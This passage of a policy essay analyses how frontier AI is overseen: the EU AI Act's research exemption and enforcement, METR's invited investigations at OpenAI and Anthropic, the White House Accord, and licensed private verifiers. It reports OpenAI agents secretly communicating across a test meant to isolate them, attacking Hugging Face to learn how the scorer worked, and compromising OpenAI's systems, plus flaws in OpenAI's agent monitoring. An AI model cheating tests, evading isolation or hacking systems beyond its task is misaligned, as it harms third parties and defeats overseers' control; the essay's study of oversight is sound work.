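The Act's wording offers some support to each side. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which suggests that its drafters wanted to protect only contained experiments. But *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An unplanned breakout does not fit that description well. It also does not look much like placing a model on the market, since the Act defines that in terms of supplying the model to others in the course of business, and OpenAI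 supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

The Commission's best textual support for the first theory is probably recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply to some internal uses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a model internally, but concedes that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because the clause bringing them under the Act refers only to placing them on the market.

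Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Parts of the Act therefore apply to unreleased models, regardless of how the exemption affects the other parts.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that its plan to assess each incident separately is "not enough for legal certainty". He is right to ask for more, because a developer planning a cybersecurity test still cannot tell whether any of the EU's rules apply, despite the Act, the Code, the guidelines and a detailed procedure. Guidance would not bind the Court of Justice, but developers would at least know what the Commission expects of them.

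If the Commission brings a case, the second theory would be fairest as a basis for punishing late reports. A developer can start reporting once its model has escaped, but it cannot go back and assess the risks of a test that was exempt when it began. Fining it for skipping that assessment would be retroactive in the way Fuller condemned.

If the Act is read narrowly, so that its duties begin only when a model is released in Europe, developers have a reason to keep their most dangerous models from the AI Office's scrutiny while still using them internally. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* suggests that Anthropic may have avoided the Act's duties by keeping its Mythos model in a closed research preview.

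### One institution as investigator and judge

The Commission investigates the provider, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. It needs no outside approval for any of these steps, and a court reviews them only if the provider brings a case. Since *Jarkesy*, American law would make much of this difficult, but the Commission has enforced EU competition law in the same way for decades.

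Its defenders point out that the people who decide understand the evidence, and that judges can examine everything afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this reasoning in *Menarini* (2011), which concerned a fine by Italy's competition authority. The court held that an authority may impose a punitive fine without a prior trial as long as a court with full jurisdiction can review it. EU judges do use their powers: in 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine against the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had made procedural errors that harmed the company's defence.

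Critics reply that investigators who have spent years building a case are poorly placed to judge it. They also object to how long court review takes. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving computer makers rebates that shut out a competitor. The case moved back and forth between the two EU courts until October 2024, when Intel finally won on the rebates.

That delay is tolerable for a fine, because the Commission can repay the money with interest. But a provider cannot recover the time its AI model spent off the market, whether 15 years or one, because the model will be obsolete by then. The case for letting the Commission act before a court reviews its decision is therefore much stronger for fines than for withdrawals, yet the Act gives judges their widest powers over fines.

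Competition procedure has a partial remedy that the AI procedure lacks. A company accused of an infringement can ask for an oral hearing, run by a hearing officer who is independent of the investigating team. The officer also settles disputes over access to the file and, though not deciding the case, can report to the commissioners that the investigators treated the company unfairly. The AI regulation provides only for written replies. Adding a hearing officer would cost little, and the Commission could go further by requiring the officer's consent before any interim order lasted more than, say, a month.

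Experience also suggests the Commission is more likely to act too late than too hastily. By December 2025 it had imposed interim measures in only one case under its current competition rules, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*. The AI Office unit that uses the new powers had only 36 staff at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and the developers it oversees can afford to hire more lawyers than that.

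Politics may slow enforcement further. The commissioners who would approve a fine also handle the EU's trade relations with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. The commissioners are formally independent of every government, and the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 despite American complaints. But the Act doesn't require them to open a case or explain why they haven't, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether they spared a developer for the sake of a trade deal or after carefully assessing its replies.

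## Evaluators with access but no power to compel: METR and the White House Accord

On 26 August 2026, three outside researchers published a long account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than two months later, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI how many such incidents there had been. The researchers had no legal powers, and they had access because OpenAI invited them. Two of the three work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

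METR does only one of an arbiter's four jobs, finding facts. It cannot enter a company uninvited, demand a document or order a repair. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), though the companies give it free use of their models.

### Seven questions about the break-in

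In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate during a hacking test in which OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

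The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. The agreement limited them to seven questions and to a period that OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. An answer of yes would spread some of the blame, but the question was fair because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

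Under the agreement, the researchers could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them, which an arbiter would have to examine before deciding whether the company had been careless. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

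According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the researchers read about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine employees. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigation's scope.

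OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected itself. When the researchers pointed out gaps in their drafts, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much broader set. This changed their understanding a good deal. If OpenAI had refused, they could only have told readers that the gaps existed.

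Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attackers, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. A government inspector would have had just as much text to analyse, but could have insisted on more time or on using another company's model.

Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had that worry.

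### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR had far more time at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training and compute, results from unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

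The access made a measurable difference. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times on its own index of test results. METR calculated 1.9 times on the same index because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, which an outsider with only public models could not have done. METR gave very little weight to some of the inside evidence, such as informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

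METR has been willing to criticise developers that give it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up. Anthropic's next public risk report, published in August after this criticism, had a related fault. In November METR said that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic also gave METR deeper access after the May criticism, which is some evidence that an evaluator can be frank and keep its access.

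An evaluator leaves much to the company. After METR's assessment, Anthropic still judged itself by a rule it had written, on grounds it chose. The rule, part of Anthropic's safety policy, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic had already promised to report on where it stood.

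### Three sets of terms for redaction

The companies could remove confidential material from all three of METR's reports, but METR's right to tell readers about it varied.

| | Break-in at OpenAI | Monitoring at OpenAI | Pace of research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Six days | Three weeks | Eleven weeks |
| What the public got | Long report with some redactions | Broad summary | Long report without most of the key evidence |
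| Could METR disclose that the company had redacted something? | Yes | No | Yes |

The right in the last row burdens a company little and helps readers a lot. Wijk and colleagues could state that, apart from the cuts they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR used the same right to warn that it could publish its overall conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR would like.

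Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in remarks reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a second evaluator or a government agency, which could read the full version in confidence and say whether it agreed. A second reading would be especially useful because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

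The other OpenAI assessment, from 21 July to 11 August, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the two nonprofits that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

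Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects everyone, but an evaluator could publish whether a repair works without describing the flaw. OpenAI seems to have acted on the findings. In October it also reported, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (a stage of training by trial and error) for its most capable models. However, METR had no right to come back and check.

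### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigation of the break-in.

Korbak said that OpenAI gave its reason for firing him only orally, and that it objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not specify what he had done or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove.

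OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It added that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

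Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not said publicly, possibly for legal reasons, what any of the three did. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Nearly everything useful that an employee could tell METR about the break-in was confidential, so someone in Korbak's position could have broken a confidentiality policy by doing the job well. If every helpful conversation breaks a rule, the company can choose whom to punish, much as overbroad criminal laws let prosecutors choose whom to charge.

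In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Until such rules exist, an employee who knows of a problem has good reason to keep quiet, whichever account of the dismissals is true. METR could do nothing about that because an invited evaluator, unlike a court or a regulator, cannot order people to testify or punish retaliation against them.

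### Narrower access than OpenAI had promised

OpenAI issued some rules the following month. On 16 November it announced that METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would send "embedded assessors" to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

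Apollo's terms allow its assessors to talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The rule is now clear to employees, but it is badly drawn. The assessors most need to hear from employees who know something that managers would rather hide, and under this rule the managers will find out when those employees come forward. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

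The arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, while Apollo has four months. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the magazine quotes come from the assessors and OpenAI.

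OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these assessments. It also reasonably fears that an assessor might take its secrets to a rival. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address that fear more directly than a list of approved colleagues does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but says it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments are fair. Because the arrangement was voluntary, OpenAI could start within two months without needing a statute, but it could also cut back its promise and face only some bad press.

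### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 spreads this kind of checking to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour in training and in use, including any attempt to hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
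3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Only the fourth layer, a board committee, can compel anything. It can tell a chief executive to delay a model, which METR never could. But its members are directors of the company they would restrain, and the auditor reports to them. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

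The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House said that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. In a weaker commitment, quoted by Reuters, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

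These deadlines are fast compared with legislation. The companies should have auditors three months after signing, while Illinois, the first state to pass a law requiring independent safety audits, will not require them until 2028. But the order is odd, because an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standard to apply until the end of January, and by then the company paying for the audit will have helped write that standard.

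Each company picks its own auditor and can largely decide what counts as an audit. OpenAI has already said that its November assessments support its commitments under the Accord, although it negotiated their scope. If other companies do the same, six "independent audits" could each cover something different, and nobody could use them to compare developers. METR at least refuses payment, though the Accord does not require auditors to do so.

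Common standards would help, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories may raise antitrust concerns by meeting to write them. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government agency could write the standards without that risk, and would be less likely to settle on whatever the least careful signatory was already doing.

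The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force that agreed on the dates has no stated power to enforce them. Its neutrality is also open to question, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memo behind the Defense Department's sanction against Anthropic.

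A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the task force's vice chairs. The commission might bring a case against a company that told customers about an audit it had never commissioned, but a company that commissioned a shallow audit and described it accurately would have kept its promise.

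## Licensed private verifiers

Bills in Congress and several states would use private auditors, as the White House Accord does, but give governments more control over who may audit and what auditors must judge. Several of these bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess whether developers manage their risks adequately.

### From regulatory markets to state bills

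The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would set the outcome it wanted, license the regulators and check whether they achieved it. The regulators would develop the methods and compete for clients.

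Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that licensing private regulators would solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to write technical requirements for AI quickly enough. Industry standards bodies have the expertise, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, officials would make that decision and specialists would carry it out. For example, a government might limit how often a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions, and a private regulator could build software that samples the bank's transactions to check that it stays within the limit.

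Companies might hire whichever verifier demands the least of them. The 2020 paper argues that a lax verifier would miss the government's target and lose its licence. That works for fraud, which happens every day, but much less well for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the careless verifier still has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one, so officials who looked only at results could rarely tell them apart.

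*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to work out how governments should reward private regulators. Paying them only for the violations they catch works badly, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking, and the regulators then have little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. A government would have to test at least some models itself to find out what the regulators missed.

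American states started with voluntary versions. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposed that companies could seek certification from an IVO and that states might protect certified companies from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification will help companies in court without fully shielding them. Virginia is studying the model.

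The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* shows how such protection could work. An IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, and the attorney general decides whether its plan is adequate. If a verified model later injures someone, the court presumes that the company is not liable. To overcome this presumption, the victim needs clear and convincing evidence that the company did something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as acting recklessly or misleading its verifier, and that this caused the injury. A lenient verifier would therefore be valuable to a company, because its certificate would protect the company from most lawsuits.

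An Ohio verifier could also change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. A verifier that weakened its tests could certify models under them until the attorney general rejected the change. The bill could prevent this by letting only stricter tests take effect immediately.

### What section 5 requires

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text of the U.S. House bill, requires verification and gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return. It applies to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They must hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for clients is licensed, so the duty never begins if no applicant qualifies.

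To get a licence, an applicant must show the Under Secretary for AI Security that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods. The bill does not require anyone to publish these plans, so outsiders would learn a verifier's methods only from its reports, after it had applied them. The Under Secretary could publish the plans and still keep individual test questions secret.

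The verifier would have much stronger access than METR had at OpenAI. The developer must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and may impose only narrow security restrictions. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The verifier must also disclose any material limit on what it could see.

Verifiers report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot suppress a bad report. If a report arrived on 1 March, the deadlines would be:

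| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommended correction |
| 22 March | The verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough, if the developer used all its time |
| 31 March | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

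The developer must respond to the recommendations, but section 5 does not clearly require it to follow them. The penalties cover missing a deadline, blocking access, redacting too much or misleading the government, but not leaving a weakness unrepaired. The Under Secretary must write rules on when "corrective action" is mandatory, but that clause appears in the part of the bill about licensing verifiers and may apply only to them.

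An earlier draft may have been stronger because, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it let an attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. In the July text, an attorney general can get an injunction only to enforce section 5. A verifier's 72-hour warning to the Commerce Secretary, which can lead to an emergency order, covers only imminent catastrophic risks. For lesser dangers, the government can mostly just ask for more reports.

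The publication rules also have gaps. The developer may redact trade secrets, security details and several other kinds of information, but must describe and justify the cuts. It does not have to publish its reply to the recommendations or the verifier's opinion of that reply. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government within seven days, but nobody has to tell the public until the next regular report. The bill also exempts these documents from freedom of information requests.

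### Would two verifiers reach the same answer?

The verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* prefers outcome standards to rules about audit methods because outcome standards settle what "safe enough" means. The bill's standard settles this only for people who already agree on how likely and how large the benefits and risks are.

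Suppose an AI model brings benefits of $20 billion a year but might cause a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. Three honest verifiers each estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

| | Estimated chance per year | Expected loss per year | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 1 in 2,000 | $2.5 billion | Acceptable |
| Verifier B | 1 in 500 | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| Verifier C | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | Not acceptable |

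Suppose licensed verifiers disagree about whether a system is safe, and nobody has the data to prove any of them wrong. A developer that knows their reputations will hire the most lenient one, so the finding will tend to be too favourable even though every verifier reports its honest judgment.

The verifiers could also disagree about benefits. If a competitor sells a model that is nearly as good, the public would lose little without this one, so a verifier could reasonably put its benefit at $1 billion. With that estimate, B would fail the model too.

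The standard has another flaw, which better estimates would not fix. Suppose B is right and a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk, saving an expected $5 billion a year. The standard does not require the developer to buy it, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The standard also lets more useful models be more dangerous. A model worth $200 billion a year could pass with almost a 4% yearly chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe. A better test would also require every safeguard that reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.

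The Under Secretary could reduce the disagreement by publishing common assumptions about what counts as a benefit and how to estimate rare losses. Verifiers would still be free to invent better tests, so this would preserve the flexibility Fathom praises in the bill, which does not write a single testing method into law.

### Following a plan and having a good one

Illinois gives its auditors an easier task. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence.

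A developer might promise in its framework to ask each new model 1,000 questions about making biological weapons, and to release the model if it answers fewer than 5%. If a model answers 4% and the developer releases it, an Illinois auditor would find that the company had kept its promise. But if each rewording of a question has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 25 versions has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A verifier judging whether the framework was adequate should object, even though the company followed it.

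Compliance audits can even penalise developers for setting stricter targets. A developer that promised to stay below 1% and reached 2% would fail, although its model was safer than the one that passed. Developers can avoid failing by promising less. The audits still have some value because they catch companies that skip their own tests, and two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company ran them.

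*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let private verifiers check compliance but never adequacy. ARI considers acceptable risk a policy choice that belongs to the government. The plan goes further than section 5 in responding to Hadfield and Clark's worry about unelected standard-setters, since the bill leaves much of the choice of acceptable risk to whoever estimates the benefits and risks.

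The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, also covers only compliance. But it would have verifiers check whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements matched what the verifiers found. The verifier would also write the public summary, which section 5 and Illinois leave to the developer. New York officials could read the unredacted report, while Illinois guarantees its officials only a redacted copy.

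| | Compulsory? | What the verifier judges | Who approves the verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Whether the developer meets a private body's standards | Attorney general | Failed |
| Ohio HB 628 | No | Whether a model meets the verifier's approved targets | Attorney general | Bill |
| New York A11636 | Yes | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Nobody until 2029, then a state office | Bill |
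| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and the law's other transparency duties | Nobody | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Yes, for the largest developers | Whether risk management is adequate | Under Secretary | Bill, under revision |

### Developers that choose and pay their judges

In all five schemes, the developer normally chooses and pays its verifier. AI Frontiers considers this the main design flaw of IVOs, because a verifier that sets high standards may lose clients.

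Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, since bond issuers usually pay for the ratings. Hill (2005), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, notes that the major agencies still rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before it declared bankruptcy. Enron had deceived almost everyone, so its case alone doesn't show that money influenced the ratings. The housing crash is more worrying, because a US government inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models also contributed to those ratings, but banks could shop around among agencies for a favourable rating.

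An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the conflict more directly. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Economists led by Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of a group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

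AI verifiers could face greater pressure, because only about five developers would have to hire one. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. Many existing assessors are small and depend financially on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

Section 5 leaves most of the protection against this to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. Illinois bans paying auditors based on their results, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for a separate compliance audit that it requires of more companies. Section 5 has no such ban for its own assessments, even though they matter more.

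Supporters of IVOs reasonably answer that a verifier's licence is worth more to it than any one client. Fathom stresses that the government can revoke the licence when a verifier's work proves unreliable. But the threat of revocation deters bad work only if officials can discover it before a catastrophe. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random, every verifier would know that its work might be checked.

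Another defence of the bill, published in Fortune (2026), compares IVOs to the outsiders who check aircraft, drugs and company accounts. The aircraft comparison is also a warning, because the US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### Taking the choice away from developers

ARI proposes that a developer choose one verifier for each type of risk and that the government assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers.

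A fund would do little by itself if developers still chose their verifiers, because a strict verifier would be chosen less often and so earn less from the fund. Having officials assign verifiers would remove this pressure to be lenient, but officials could then send a hostile verifier to a company they disliked. Assigning verifiers at random from a list of qualified ones would protect against both problems.

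ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. With five developers, even a verifier that served all of them equally would get 20% of its fees from each. A lower cap would force it to find other work, so the cap could not be very strict at first.

The government could also do the testing itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that officials normally turn to private assessors when the government has too many assessments to handle. With about five frontier developers, government testers might start sooner, and they would not depend on developers for their pay. They could also use classified information about weapons. Khan accepts that the work may grow as developers release more versions, and that the government would have trouble matching industry salaries.

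The reply in the Washington Examiner is that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing verifiers may well invent them faster than one agency would. But that is a better reason to pay private researchers to develop tests than to let developers choose who applies them. ARI's plan starts with government examiners and adds private verifiers later if enough good ones appear.

Private verifiers do have one advantage over government testers, which is some independence from the White House. In the dispute over Fable 5, the administration would have found it awkward to ignore a credible private finding that the jailbreak was minor. The Under Secretary's power over licences reduces that independence, because a verifier might hesitate to contradict the department that licenses it.

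The bill's check on the market is an annual report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would count the verifiers, assess their independence and recommend changes. The report could reveal that two firms had most of the business, or that a developer's former employees ran its verifier. But the GAO would not have to redo the verifiers' assessments, and it would have no power over licences.

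### Making insurers bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes replacing IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. A developer could still choose a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger. It would therefore have good reason to inspect the developer closely and charge more for weak safeguards.

The weakness of this approach is that an insurer can lose only what it has. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers a model that has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year to prevent the disaster.

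AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return for accepting the risk of a disaster. The existing market, mostly for storms and earthquakes, is worth only tens of billions of dollars, so bonds could do much more to improve incentives to prevent a $20 billion cyberattack than to prevent a pandemic.

Insurers may not want the business either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good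 way to verify customers' security. An employee of an AI insurance start-up, writing for LawAI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just help customers avoid liability through legal manoeuvres.

Insurance therefore probably needs verifiers too. One sensible arrangement is for the insurer to choose and pay the verifier, since an insurer wants to know about problems before it sets a price. For damage beyond what insurers can pay, the government would still have to set the standard.

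### Disciplining a verifier and contesting its findings

Section 5 makes the Under Secretary mainly responsible for disciplining verifiers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if, for example, it loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or models it verified fail the standard. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This encourages verifiers to report problems openly, but may also encourage them to recommend far more than necessary.

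Revocation will be a weak threat if there are only two or three verifiers. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large accounting firms. When US prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005 instead of indicting it, many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. An Under Secretary might tolerate a poor verifier because developers had no other verifier to use. Fines would be easier to impose, but the bill's fines apply only to developers. A verifier that lied to the government could still face prosecution under the general law on false statements.

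Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the licensed verifier that assessed the model. The verifier is immune from claims over the model's catastrophic risks unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier knowingly approved a model that then caused $5 billion of purely financial damage, the companies that lost the money could not recover any of it from the verifier. ARI would allow verifiers some protection while government examiners check the same risks, but not once the public depends on the verifiers' work.

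The immunity doesn't seem to cover a developer's claim that a harsh report lost it business, because such a claim involves no catastrophe. A verifier could then be sued for being too strict but almost never for being too lenient. Congress could correct this by protecting honest findings, whether strict or lenient, and letting victims sue over reckless ones.

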